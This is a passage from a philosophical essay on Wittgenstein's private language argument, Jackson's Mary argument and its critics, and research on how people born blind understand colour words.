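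Law also criticizes the version of the argument based on stage-setting. If pointing cannot start a language, public language must have started in some other way, and Law sees no reason why one person could not start a private language in the same way. A defender of Wittgenstein can answer that public language grew out of reactions people share, such as crying when hurt or looking where somebody points, and that a sensation with no outward sign produces no such reactions. This answer is plausible, but it does not prove that a language could not begin differently.

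In the third version, Hacker argues that the diarist must remember the original S to recognise it when it recurs, but must already know what "S" means to call up the right memory. Law replies that people can pick out a red flower without consulting a mental sample, so perhaps the diarist can recognise S just as directly. This is a fair answer, but it still assumes there is a right and a wrong way for her to go on using "S".

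The argument is therefore strongest against someone who tries to name a sensation without any prior concepts, and weaker against someone who already has a language and notices something new in her experience.

### Pointing to a colour and pointing inward

Chalmers asked why seeing red is like this, rather than like that. In *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?* Hacker objects that "like this" is meaningful only when there is something to point to. A woman can point to a red sample and say that she sees the colour of the apple like this. If she only attends to her own experience, Hacker thinks she might as well say "This is this". Following Wittgenstein, he compares her to a traveller in a hurry who presses against the inside of a car as though he could push it along.

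A colour sample supplies several things the diarist lacks. It stays the same while experiences come and go. In Law's example, a man defines "puce" by a coloured card, puts the card in a drawer, and later compares it with something he thinks is puce. Other people can also look at the card, and they know how to use it because they have learned to match its colour and ignore its size and shape.

Samples can even show how things look to a particular person. Someone with a cataract might point to a brownish card and say that white paper now looks like that, and a friend would learn something about her experience. But samples cannot settle Locke's speculation that two people might see colours differently while using the same words, because both would choose the same card for a ripe tomato. Believers in private qualities would say that the card leaves out the quality they mean, and Hacker would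 say that they have not identified any quality for it to leave out. To decide between them, we need to return to the diary example.

### A solitary islander and an unfamiliar smell

A. J. Ayer objected to Wittgenstein in 1954 with the example of a Robinson Crusoe who grows up alone on an island without having learned to speak. Ayer thought this Crusoe could surely invent names for the birds he saw and for his own sensations.

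Some of Wittgenstein's defenders felt obliged to say that such a Crusoe is impossible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia says this is unnecessary. Crusoe lives among things that exist independently of his impressions, so he could connect a sound with a kind of bird and later remember or forget the connection. A visitor could learn the word by watching him, and could learn his word for pain by watching him stub his toe. His language is therefore not private in Wittgenstein's sense, although nobody else speaks it. If Crusoe names a feeling that never shows in anything he does, he is in the same position as the diarist.

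Ayer also argued that all checking has to end in simple recognition. A traveller who looks up a train has to trust her eyes when she reads the timetable, and he thought the diarist could likewise trust herself to recognise S. This is a good reply if the argument is about unreliable memory. But Wittgenstein had discussed a traveller who tries to confirm a departure time by picturing the page of the timetable. Her picture can help only because there is a real page for it to match. If there were no real page, he said, she would be like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Similarly, the diarist can recognise S only if something already settles what S is.

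Another response is that the argument doesn't affect the words people actually use for sensations, because those words are tied to things other people can observe. Wittgenstein agreed, and gave the diarist's "S" such a tie. Suppose she finds that whenever she writes "S", an instrument shows that her blood pressure has risen. She can now tell people that it is rising without using the instrument, so "S" has a use that they can learn. But it no longer matters whether she has recognised the sensation correctly, as long as her blood pressure rises whenever she thinks she has it. She can still notice that S tingles on some days and burns on others, and she can say so because "tingles" and "burns" are public words.

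Philosophers now discuss this question in terms of phenomenal concepts, which people gain by having an experience and use to think about it. Some physicalists use the idea to explain what Mary learns when she leaves her black-and-white room. Papineau, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Private Language Argument*, argues that such concepts are inconsistent with Wittgenstein's argument. *Phenomenal Concepts are Consistent with Wittgenstein’s Private Language Argument* replies that they conflict only if one misunderstands the concepts or the argument, or interprets them too narrowly. de Sá Pereira holds that people can recognise pain by introspection only after learning that pain usually causes certain behaviour.

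De Sá Pereira's claim seems too strong for smells. A guest who wakes in a strange house may notice a smell she has never smelled, and notice it again the next morning, without knowing what usually causes it. But her position differs from the diarist's because she already has the concept of a smell, and she can take her host to the spot, where he can smell it too, and ask, "What's that?"

### Chalmers's concepts that contain the experience

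Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, explains how a person might have a concept of the kind Wittgenstein rejected. Someone looking at a tomato can think of its look as the quality that red things usually cause in people, the one they usually cause in her, or "this quality, whatever it is". Each of these concepts picks out the quality by its relation to something else. Chalmers thinks she can also attend to the quality and form a concept of it as the quality it is. He calls this a direct phenomenal concept and holds that the quality she is experiencing partly makes up the concept, much as a word in quotation marks is a name that contains the word it names.

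Suppose Mary, on first seeing a tomato, forms a direct concept R and thinks "this quality is R". Chalmers says this belief cannot be false, because the quality she is thinking about gives R its content. Most beliefs about experience are less secure. A man who expects to be burnt may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one, because he is applying a concept he already had.

Chalmers accepts that a language with words for such concepts would be "private", in that only one person could use it with full competence. Other people could use Mary's word only to mean whatever she means by it. But he says he has seen no version of Wittgenstein's argument that makes a strong case against his view. He thinks some versions demand too much by requiring the owner of a concept to be able to recognise later cases correctly, since a person could form a concept moments before she died. In his view, the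 concept only has to apply truly or falsely to actual and imaginary cases now.

This is a good reply about the diarist's first day. Mary can be wrong that her sister is having an R experience, even though she can't be wrong that her own present experience is R, so R does more than label whatever she is experiencing. The second day is harder to explain because, according to Chalmers, a direct concept lasts no longer than the experience it contains, apart from perhaps a few moments of vivid memory. Afterwards Mary has only what he calls a standing concept, which is usually less precise. He suggests that its content depends on faint traces of the original experience and on her dispositions to have such traces and to recognise the quality, but he does not try to work this out. If "recognise" means "recognise correctly", we still need to know what makes her correct. If it means only that the quality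 seems familiar to her, whatever seems right to her will be right.

Chalmers could say that Monday's experience sets the standard, and that Tuesday's either has the same quality or does not, whether or not anyone can tell. But qualities can be the same in some respects and different in others. He notes that two people attending to the same patch of colour may form different concepts, one of an exact shade and the other of a broader range, and attributes this to differences in the thinking behind their attention. That thinking serves the same purpose as Wittgenstein's stage-setting. Chalmers leaves open what it consists of, and it is not obvious that only a public language could provide it.

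He also assumes that experiences have qualities we cannot define in physical or functional terms. Someone who grants this can make sense of a private concept, at least for a person who can already think about her experiences. Wittgenstein would have asked what it means to say that two experiences have the same quality when nobody's use of words, including the speaker's own, has settled what counts as the same. The same difficulty arises for Dennett's coffee taster Chase, who insisted that his coffee tasted just as it had six years before.

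### The beetle and what the argument would remove

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Sec. 293, Wittgenstein imagines people who each have a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. They might all have different things in their boxes, or the things might keep changing. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, it would not be the name of a thing in a box, since the word could be used the same way even if a box were empty. People sometimes take Wittgenstein to have denied that there are sensations, usually with this example in mind.

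Wittgenstein concluded from this that if we treat a word for a sensation as a label on a private object, the object "drops out of consideration as irrelevant". Pain is plainly relevant to how people use the word "pain", so the sensible conclusion is that the word does not work like such a label. In section 304 he answers "Not at all" to an imaginary critic who accuses him of making the sensation a nothing.

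So even if the argument is sound, the drinker still experiences coffee. She can enjoy the smell, recognise it, and tell someone that the coffee has gone stale. The argument would refute only a theory of how words for experiences get their meaning, which Hacker finds in Descartes and Locke. It would not show that anyone can convey the smell in words to a person who has never smelled coffee.

Commentators disagree about whether the argument shows the claim "a private language is possible" to be false or nonsensical. Stephen Mulhall, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, favours the second view. He holds that "a private language" does not pick out any definite thing that people are unable to have, so Wittgenstein has not discovered a limit on what language can do.

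Someone could accept all this and still say, "Experiences have qualities that nobody can name." The sentence uses only public words, and the argument does not prove it false, since failing to name something doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. But people who say this usually support it by attending to an experience and thinking, "I mean this." If pointing inward picks nothing out, they need another reason to believe in such qualities.

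## What Mary lacks when she does not "know what it is like"

Frank Jackson's story of Mary offers a reason that does not depend on introspection. Mary, a brilliant specialist in vision, lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns all the physical facts about what happens when people look at a ripe tomato or the sky, from the wavelengths that reach the eye to the movements of the throat and lungs that produce the words "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours. In 1982 Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something about the world and about how people see it.

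Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument like this:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before her release, her knowledge of other people is incomplete, because she learns something about them when she gets out.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that the physicalist story misses.

"Physical" covers completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal facts. The premises concern other people because physicalists can easily agree that Mary's own experiences change. While she was in the room, she had no experience of red, so there were no facts about it for her to miss. But other people were looking at tomatoes all along, and Jackson thought Mary would realise on her release that their experiences had a feature she had known nothing about.

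Jackson claimed that Mary would not know what it is like to see red, not that she could never imagine it. If physicalism were true, she would know without having to imagine anything. Her ignorance also isn't just slowness to draw conclusions, because when she sees the tomato, she won't say that she could have worked this out in the room with a little more logic.

### Deducing, saying and grasping

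In David Lodge's novel *Thinks…*, a scientist describes Mary's story as an argument for qualia being "ineffable and irreducible". Byrne (2006), in *There's Something About Mary*, a review of a book of essays on the argument, calls the scientist's explanation seriously confused. It is easy to get confused here, because people make several different claims about what Mary learns:

- Nobody could deduce it from physics.
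- Nobody could put it into words.
- Nobody could grasp it without having had the experience.

A fact that can't be deduced from physics may still be possible to state, even to someone with no experience of what it describes. If there were a non-physical ghost in the attic, nobody could deduce this from physics, but "There is a ghost in the attic" would state it, even to a child who had never met a ghost. The philosopher C. D. Broad came close to making this distinction in 1925. He imagined an archangel who could see every atom and do any calculation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Broad thought the archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose but not how it would smell, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Broad therefore denied that the archangel could deduce the smell, but he apparently did not deny that somebody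 could tell him about it.

Jackson's conclusion depends on the claim about deduction. In a footnote he explains that physicalists need not express everything they know in the language of physics. They must claim only that someone who knew everything this language can express would know everything.

The claim about words gives a different argument, which Pruss (2018) states in *A simple version of the Mary argument*. The premises are that if physicalism is true, a finished physics can express all of reality, and that qualia are ineffable. The conclusion is that physicalism is false. Pruss notes that the argument is valid, but it is valid only if "ineffable" means "beyond what physics can express". The failure to describe the smell of coffee to someone who has never smelled it shows only that the smell is hard to convey, so it does not support the premise that qualia are ineffable in that sense.

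Pruss himself suggested in the discussion below his post that physicalists could reject the other premise. Physics textbooks explain how light behaves, but they may rely on readers to know from experience what light is. Someone who had never seen light might then be missing something about light, which is physical. The philosopher Owen Flanagan similarly distinguished the view that everything is physical from the view that the language of physics can express everything. He thought Mary's case might refute only the second.

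Jackson's premises do not mention ineffability, but people may accept them because they already believe qualia are ineffable. Paul Churchland objected that a dualist, who believes in non-physical qualia, could lecture Mary about them on her black-and-white television. She would still learn something on her release, so the argument would refute dualism too. Jackson replied that black-and-white lessons could plausibly teach her all of physics, but could not give her the full dualist account of qualia. She might learn from the lectures, for example, that the quale for yellow differs from the quale for blue nearly as much as white differs from black, but she would not learn everything about qualia.

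This reply saves the argument, but it shows why the story is so persuasive. David Lewis observed that people start out believing that "lessons couldn't help" Mary, whether in physics or in anything else. If no lessons of any kind could teach her what red looks like, the failure of her physics lessons is not good evidence that physics has left out a fact.

### The premise about what Mary can think

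The claim about grasping creates a more serious problem. Byrne sets out a fuller version of the argument and then, following Daniel Stoljar and others, adds a premise that most versions leave out. In simplified form it runs:

1. In the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colours and colour experiences.
2. If physicalism is true, all the other facts about colour experiences follow from these by reasoning alone.
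3. If physicalism is true, Mary can at least think of all those other facts while she is in the room.
4. On her release, she learns a fact about colour experiences that she could not have worked out in the room.
5. Therefore physicalism is false.

To show why the argument needs the added premise 3, Byrne imagines a monkey who is a superb logician but knows only simple arithmetic. The monkey knows that there are seventeen peanuts on the floor. Mathematicians have proved that there are exactly seventeen symmetry groups of the plane, which are the basic types of repeating wallpaper pattern. So it follows by reasoning alone that there are as many peanuts as symmetry groups. The monkey can't reach this conclusion because he doesn't know what a symmetry group is, but nobody would infer from this that something about wallpaper is non-mathematical.

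Mary may be like the monkey, a point Benj Hellie makes in *Inexpressible Truths and the Allure of the Knowledge Argument* (2004), which Byrne discusses. Hellie asks readers to call up an experience of red, attend to its character, and wonder whether this is what it is like to see a red thing. Mary could not have wondered that while she was in the room. Byrne adds that it is as natural to imagine her exclaiming "I never even thought …!" as "I never knew …!"

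A physicalist who finds the story convincing can therefore accept that Mary learns something and reject premise 3. If nobody can grasp a fact about red without having seen red, Mary could not deduce that fact because she lacked the necessary concepts. The claim that experience is necessary for grasping the fact therefore weakens Jackson's argument, even though it sounds like support for it.

Hellie's own version of the argument concludes that there is a true proposition Mary does not know in the room. A person needs what Hellie calls a "reflective/sympathetic concept" of the experience to think this proposition. Hellie and Byrne have both argued that language cannot express such concepts. One argument for this is that Mary can read and believe the sentence "Ripe tomatoes look red to people" in the room, yet she still learns something on her release, so the sentence cannot express what she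 learns. The same applies to every other sentence in every public language, because she could have read them all in the room.

The argument is weak where it moves from what Mary understood by the sentence to what the sentence expresses. Derek Ball and Michael Tye point out that people can use a concept they only partly understand by relying on other speakers. A patient can correctly believe that he has arthritis, and say so, with only a vague idea of what arthritis is. Mary may have been in the same position with "look red". The truth would then be expressible in English, although the English sentence could not convey it to her. Torin Alter replies that Mary gains mastery of the concept. That is plausible, but if he is right, her neighbours, who already had this mastery, could express the truth to one another in ordinary words.

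### A prisoner who has seen colours

Defenders of Jackson can repair the story by giving Mary the missing concept before testing her knowledge. Nida-Rümelin (1995), in *What Mary Couldn't Know*, calls "knowing what it's like" a misleading phrase for what Mary lacks. Her character Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with abstract paintings and coloured furniture, but with nothing, such as a banana, whose colour she could identify. Marianna looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and wonders which of them matches the way a clear sky looks to most people. She can now consider the right answer, but she does not know that it is right.

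Unlike Mary, Marianna could easily learn what she doesn't know if someone told her that the second slide is the right one. So once she has the concept, nothing ineffable keeps her from learning the fact.

The remaining question is whether she could deduce the answer from physics. She might scan her own brain while looking at each slide and compare the results with scans of people looking at the sky. Jackson's defenders will say that she is assuming that similar brains have similar experiences, and that she cannot learn this from physics alone. Byrne notes that this reply turns the argument into a different one, which starts from the claim that we can conceive of all the physical facts holding without the facts about experience. That argument may succeed, but it no longer depends on Mary's education.

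### Knowing how

Other philosophers accept that Mary gains knowledge but deny that she learns a fact. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities. Lewis called this "knowing-how" rather than "knowing-that". Once Mary has seen red, she can remember, imagine and recognise it.

This would make the ineffability of red ordinary. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading a manual, but we don't conclude that cycling involves facts that no manual can state. Lewis also argued against what he thought was the only alternative, that experience gives people a special kind of information, which would rule out possibilities that physics leaves open. Such information would be incompatible with physicalism, and the abilities explain everything it would explain.

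Jackson objected that Mary can doubt what she has learned. In his example, she hears a lecture on scepticism about other minds while still in the room. When she sees her first tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people experience, but then she remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from a single case. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so Jackson concluded that she must be wondering whether she has gained factual knowledge about others. He admitted that he had no proof of this, but the example shows that Mary can now ask a new question with a true or false answer.

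Someone can also be able to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like, or know what it is like without being able to imagine it. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who can visualise any shade that lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but she has seen burgundy red and fire red, and she learns that cherry red is midway between them. She can imagine cherry red, but until she does, she does not know what it is like to see it. Conversely, a man who cannot visualise anything surely knows what seeing green is like while he is staring at a lawn. Lewis could reply that the man can still recognise green, but it seems odd to say that he does not know what seeing green is like until he sees it a second time.

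Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson raised a different objection in 2001, which Sassarini (2025) examines in *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?* They argued that knowing how to do something is a way of knowing a fact. A woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it in a practical manner. Part of the evidence is that "knows how" resembles "knows where" and "knows when", which concern facts. Italian and German also have separate verbs for knowing facts and for being familiar with things, and speakers use the factual verb for "knowing how". On this view, Lewis contradicted himself when he said that Mary learns how to imagine red but learns no fact.

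Yuri Cath's account avoids the objection. In the room, Mary knew exactly what happens in the brain of someone imagining red. So she already knew that this process is a way to imagine red, but only as a theorist. On her release she comes to know the same fact practically. The account keeps much of what Lewis wanted, but it is incompatible with his claim that Mary gains no factual knowledge, since her new way of knowing the fact is itself factual knowledge.

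### Being acquainted

In English, we also speak of "knowing" people and places. A biographer may know every recorded fact about a living singer and still not know her. When they meet, the biographer can become acquainted with her without learning any new fact.

Conee proposed in 1994 that Mary gains acquaintance, a third type of knowledge distinct from both facts and skills. Being acquainted with something means being aware of it in the most direct way possible, which for a quality of experience means having the experience. If that quality is a physical property, Mary could know every fact about it while still in the room without being acquainted with it. Tye later adopted a similar reply, which he and Grzankowski developed further in *What Acquaintance Teaches*.

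The acquaintance reply also gives a simple account of ineffability. As Shabasson remarks, if knowledge of an experience is not knowledge of a proposition, that would presumably explain why nobody can pass it on in words. The philosopher A. W. Moore holds a more general view of this type in *Ineffability and Religion*, where he argues that no truths are ineffable but some states of knowledge are.

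Language provides some evidence against this reading. Italians use *conoscere* for knowing a person and *sapere* for knowing a fact. If knowing what red is like were acquaintance, we would expect them to use *conoscere* for it. Sassarini points out that they use *sapere*, and that Germans likewise use *wissen*, their verb for knowing facts. She grants that grammar could mislead us about what such knowledge is. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* finds the argument from grammar unconvincing and favours the view that Mary's new knowledge is not propositional.

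Even if Mary gains acquaintance, she probably gains something else as well. The biographer who meets the singer may think, "So she's like that with her friends too," which is true or false. Similarly, Mary can think, "So this is how tomatoes look to people." Acquaintance seems to make the thought possible, but it isn't the same as knowing that the thought is true. Brie Gertler adds that physicalists who appeal to acquaintance must explain why having an experience is the most direct way of knowing a physical property, when scientists learn about most physical properties by measuring them.

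### A new concept of an old fact

Many physicalists have concluded that Mary does gain factual knowledge, but of a fact she already knew under a different concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice. If he has forgotten that he is John, he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he finally says "I am in Amsterdam", he has learned something, although arguably he had not missed any fact about anyone's location.

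Brian Loar explained Mary's case through phenomenal concepts, which he took to be abilities to recognise a type of experience while having it. Such a concept refers to a physical property of the brain directly rather than through a description. David Papineau suggested that people think about experiences by using examples of them. To think about seeing blue, someone may imagine seeing blue, and the imagined experience stands for others of its kind. On either account, Mary could not have formed the concept in the room. No description can give it to her, although the description she learned there leaves out no facts.

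Sassarini compares Mary with a woman called Jane. Jane knows that Hesperus is the brightest planet in the evening, and later learns that Phosphorus is the brightest in the morning. Both are names for Venus, but Jane doesn't know this until somebody tells her. While still in the room, Mary knows that experiences of red have a certain physical property, which she labels "ph-red". When she first sees something red, she calls the feel of the experience "wow". Later somebody tells her that wow is ph-red.

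Philosophers of language disagree about whether Jane learns a new proposition, gains new knowledge of an old one, or already knew that Hesperus is Phosphorus without recognising it in those words. Sassarini argues that the same three options apply to Mary. If so, our feeling that she learns something need not come from anything specific to consciousness.

Jane has two ways of thinking about Venus because Venus has two properties, being bright in the evening and being bright in the morning. If "wow" likewise picks out Mary's brain state by the way it feels, then the feel seems to be a second property of the state, which the physicalist also has to explain. If "wow" is instead a bare label, like "that", Mary seems to discover too little. Tye once rejected the new-concept reply partly for this reason, saying that if anyone ever made a significant discovery, Mary does.

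Sassarini answers that acquaintance can present a property directly, rather than by means of another property. She also asks what would make a discovery "substantial". If it must change what Mary can rationally doubt, a new way of thinking is enough. If it must reveal a new fact, the objection assumes that physicalism is false. This is a good reply to the demand as it stands, but it leaves acquaintance largely unexplained.

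### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argued that no version of the new-concept reply can work. He asked whether we can conceive of a creature physically identical to Mary that lacks whatever features of phenomenal concepts the physicalist uses to explain her situation.

- If we can, physics does not explain why people have such concepts, and the physicalist has replaced one mystery with another.
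- If we can't, then zombies have the concepts too, since they are physically identical to us. But a zombie Mary would not learn what it is like to see red on leaving her room, because for her it would not be like anything. So having the concepts cannot be what explains the real Mary's discovery.

In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet challenge the claim that a zombie's knowledge would be poorer than ours. A zombie Mary would also leave her room, form a new recognitional concept, and find that she could not have deduced her new thoughts from physics. Her concept would refer to a state of hers that has no feel, and her thoughts about that state could be as true as Mary's thoughts about red. To insist that zombie Mary has learned less, one must include the feel itself in the description of what Mary knows. But the physicalist set out to explain why a person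 who knew all the physics would still gain new thoughts on seeing red, and recognitional concepts explain that.

Murillo-Lara objects to the same half of the dilemma on different grounds. If sharing our situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies fail to share it simply because they lack one type of mental state we have. We then can't infer from this failure whether the concepts explain our own case.

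Carruthers and Veillet's reply seems the better one because it explains so much of what people say about experience. A zombie coffee drinker would complain that no description captures the smell. If physics can explain her complaint, it can presumably explain ours, so the complaint alone is not evidence for anything non-physical. Chalmers can still answer that he is certain of something the zombie lacks, but that answer relies on his certainty about his own experience and no longer on what Mary failed to learn from her books.

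### Dennett's Mary and RoboMary

Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She notices at once that it is the wrong colour. She knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect the nervous system, so she can tell from her own reactions which colour she is seeing. Dennett thinks readers expect her to be fooled because they imagine someone who knows a great deal of physics rather than all of it.

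This is a fair warning about relying on the story, but the trick does not settle whether Mary learns anything. Even if she recognises blue by its effects, she may still be learning what blue looks like as she does so.

Dennett describes a robot called RoboMary in *Sweet Dreams*. Robots of her model normally have colour cameras, but hers are black and white. She has everything else she needs for colour vision. She studies other robots of her model and learns which internal codes a ripe tomato produces in them. She then writes a program that adds the right codes to the grey pictures from her own cameras. When engineers install her colour cameras, she notices no difference.

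An obvious objection is that RoboMary has given herself colour experiences, which is like letting herself out of the room. Dennett responded with a second robot whose colour system is locked to shades of grey. Locked RoboMary builds a working model of herself without the lock. She shows the model a tomato and compares the state it enters with her own state when she sees the tomato in grey. Then she adjusts her memories, expectations and reactions until they match the model's. Without having registered red, she is now in the state that seeing red would have left her in, and Dennett says that she knows what it is like to see red.

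From a description alone, Locked RoboMary can calculate precisely which state to enter, but she still has to enter it to know what it is like. Dennett could say that all learning changes the learner, since someone who follows a proof also ends up with a different brain. But a proof changes people through their understanding of it, whereas an engineer who understood nothing could type Locked RoboMary's adjustments into another robot with the same result. The description works like a recipe, which a cook can follow perfectly without tasting anything until the dish is ready. Kukla's warning against counting brain surgery as a way of expressing something in language applies here.

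So RoboMary does not show that words can convey red. But if Dennett is right about the locked robot, a person can know what an experience is like without having had it. She needs only to be in the state that the experience normally leaves behind. Jackson came to agree. He wrote that it was always a mistake to say that only people who have seen red or felt pain could know what these are like, because "false 'memory' traces are enough".

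### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson's doubts began with the causes of Mary's knowledge. In 1982 he had accepted that if qualia are not physical, they probably have no effects on the physical world, including on what people say and believe. That makes it hard to see how anyone could know about them. He had answered that a report in one newspaper can be good evidence that another carries a similar report, although neither caused the other, because both come from the same event. Similarly, a person's behaviour and her qualia might both come from her brain.

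Jackson later decided that this answer fails. Readers can infer what is in the other newspaper only because they have learned how newspapers work from the effects newspapers have had on them. Jackson now holds that people should not have opinions that go beyond what the best account of the causes of those opinions requires. Purely physical causes take Mary from not knowing what red is like to knowing it, so what she learns should not go beyond the physical facts.

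That gave Jackson a reason to think the argument was wrong, but he still had to explain why it seems right. His explanation is that sensory experience gives people complicated information unusually fast. Learning how something relates to many other things normally takes work. For example, a visitor who wants to know whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the season has to collect records and compare them. People notice more quickly that a thing is round. Jackson thinks that seeing red gives people complicated information about relations just as quickly, so they mistake it for information about a simple inner quality. They can't find that quality in physics, so they conclude that it is not physical.

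Jackson developed this idea in *Mind and Illusion* (2003). He argued that seeing a tomato represents the tomato as having a certain property, and that people wrongly think the experience itself has that property. According to Byrne, Jackson then agreed with Nemirow and Lewis that what Mary gains is abilities.

Byrne doubts that this explains the mistake. Tomatoes are red, so perhaps Mary learns something about tomatoes. Even if nothing were red, her experience would still represent redness, and she might learn that it does. Jackson thinks physical facts will turn out to imply all facts about what experiences represent, but no theory has yet shown how. Byrne asks why we should give up the plain judgment that Mary learns something for an unfinished theory.

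Jackson's argument from causes holds up better. It applies directly to the claim that the smell of coffee has a non-physical quality that no one can describe. If that quality has no effect on what people say, it is not the reason they call the smell indescribable.

### The argument since then

Alter still defends the argument in *The Matter of Consciousness* (2023). He takes physical knowledge to be knowledge of structure, which a person could express using only the vocabulary of logic, mathematics, laws of nature and perhaps space and time. This makes the premise about Mary's education clearer, and it is hard to see how the look of red could follow from statements in that vocabulary. But a physicalist can also more easily reply that some physical facts are not purely structural, and that Mary's books left them out.

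*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that Mary has a complete description of colour vision but has never undergone the process described, and that her story shows only that describing a process is different from going through it. The paper also reports that Jackson adopted the new-concept reply after changing his mind, which does not fit his agreement with Nemirow and Lewis. The distinction between describing a process and going through it is sound, but it does not explain why someone who has not gone through a process should be ignorant of how it feels. A doctor who has never had measles can know everything about measles except, it seems, how it feels to have it. The replies about abilities, acquaintance and concepts are attempts to explain why the ignorance is limited to this one respect.

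Other philosophers have used Jackson's story to argue against a different view. Robert Howell argues that it refutes objectivism, the view that an objective description of the world could give a complete understanding of it. Mary had all the objective information, but she understood more after seeing red. Everything might still be physical, if people can fully understand some physical facts only by having certain experiences. Critics ask in what sense such facts would be physical. Tim Crane and others have raised this worry about similar positions, since some opponents of physicalism also say that the physical facts fix everything else.

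Coffee drinkers usually complain that someone who has only read about coffee does not fully understand what it smells like. This is closer to Howell's conclusion than to Jackson's, because it can be true whatever the smell is made of.

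## Whether someone without an experience can understand the words for it

When coffee drinkers say that someone who has only read about coffee does not understand its smell, they might mean that she has a poor grasp of the words, or that she understands the words but lacks something else. Colour words offer the best test, because psychologists have studied how people born blind use them. In the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes a common intuition, going back to Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" and tomatoes are "red" but would still have no deep understanding of colour.

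A person who understands the word "red" can usually do at least five things:

- use the word correctly, for example by calling ripe strawberries red
- draw the right inferences, such as that a ball that is red all over is not also green all over
- judge which colours are alike, and put red nearer to orange than to green
- recognise red on sight
- imagine red with her eyes closed

Most sighted adults have all five abilities, so they seldom need to say which one they mean by "understands". But a person can have some without the others. A toddler may fetch the red ball every time before he can say whether red is more like orange or green. Many people who can't call up the smell of frying onions would still say they understand the words "frying onions". Experiments can show which abilities a blind speaker has, but we also have to decide which ones the word "understand" requires.

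### Speakers born blind

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published an influential study of blind children's language in 1985. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, says the study showed that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Her case shows that a blind child can avoid taking "yellow" to mean the texture of a marigold, a mistake Locke suggested a blind person might make. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites the same study as evidence that blind people use colour words, and verbs such as "look" and "see", in the right contexts.

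Blind people can also learn which colours are alike. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, in 1978 Gloria Marmor gave blind adults 36 cards, each with a pair of colour words such as green and gold, and asked them to rank the pairs by similarity. Hauptman and her colleagues cite Marmor's study and several later ones as evidence that blind and sighted adults share this knowledge. *Consensus Paper* says more cautiously that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle.

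In 2021, Judy Kim, Bedny and their colleagues tested the inferences that 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults made about colour. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their three experiments. In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 kinds of object and judged whether two objects of the same kind were likely to be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and thought this less likely for two books.

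The second experiment was about an imaginary island whose inhabitants used unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that supplied power. No participant could have heard what colour these objects usually were, yet the two groups again made similar predictions about whether the next one would be the same colour. In the third experiment, participants explained why things have the colours they do. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention, and a quarter said that the colour made the object easier to see.

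Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) describes a blind participant who thought that polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The participant knew that black things absorb heat, so this looks like a mistake about bears rather than about the word "black", and telling the participant that polar bears are white would correct it.

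Hauptman and her colleagues asked how people reach such conclusions. In 2025 they had 19 blind and 59 sighted adults estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects would have. Many colours would be useful for half the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual. The researchers compared each person's estimates with the average of a separate sighted group, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Blind participants averaged 0.59 and sighted participants 0.72.

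When asked about the fairy-tale book, a sighted participant recalled that the ones at home were colourful. A blind participant inferred that it would be colourful from its purpose, saying that such books were meant for children and that colours would catch a child's attention.

Blind people's knowledge of vision is less accurate where exact amounts matter. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model of intuitive theories of vision*, told 20 blind and 40 sighted adults about someone who glanced or stared at another person from right next to them, from across the street or from the far end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to notice things such as eye colour or a hat. Everyone knew that small and distant things are harder to see. But in a statistical model fitted to the ratings, doubling the distance made a feature about 8 per cent less visible according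 to the blind participants, and 16 or 22 per cent less visible according to the two sighted groups. The difference may arise because people more often say "far away" than "80 metres away". If so, more exact descriptions could remove it.

Blind people even share some of sighted people's stranger associations with colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people did. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, discuss similar associations that many people born blind share, such as red with hot and blue with cold.

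Blind people may use their knowledge of colour differently from sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. Similarly, a traveller may know how to convert Fahrenheit into Celsius but still not think in Fahrenheit when choosing a coat.

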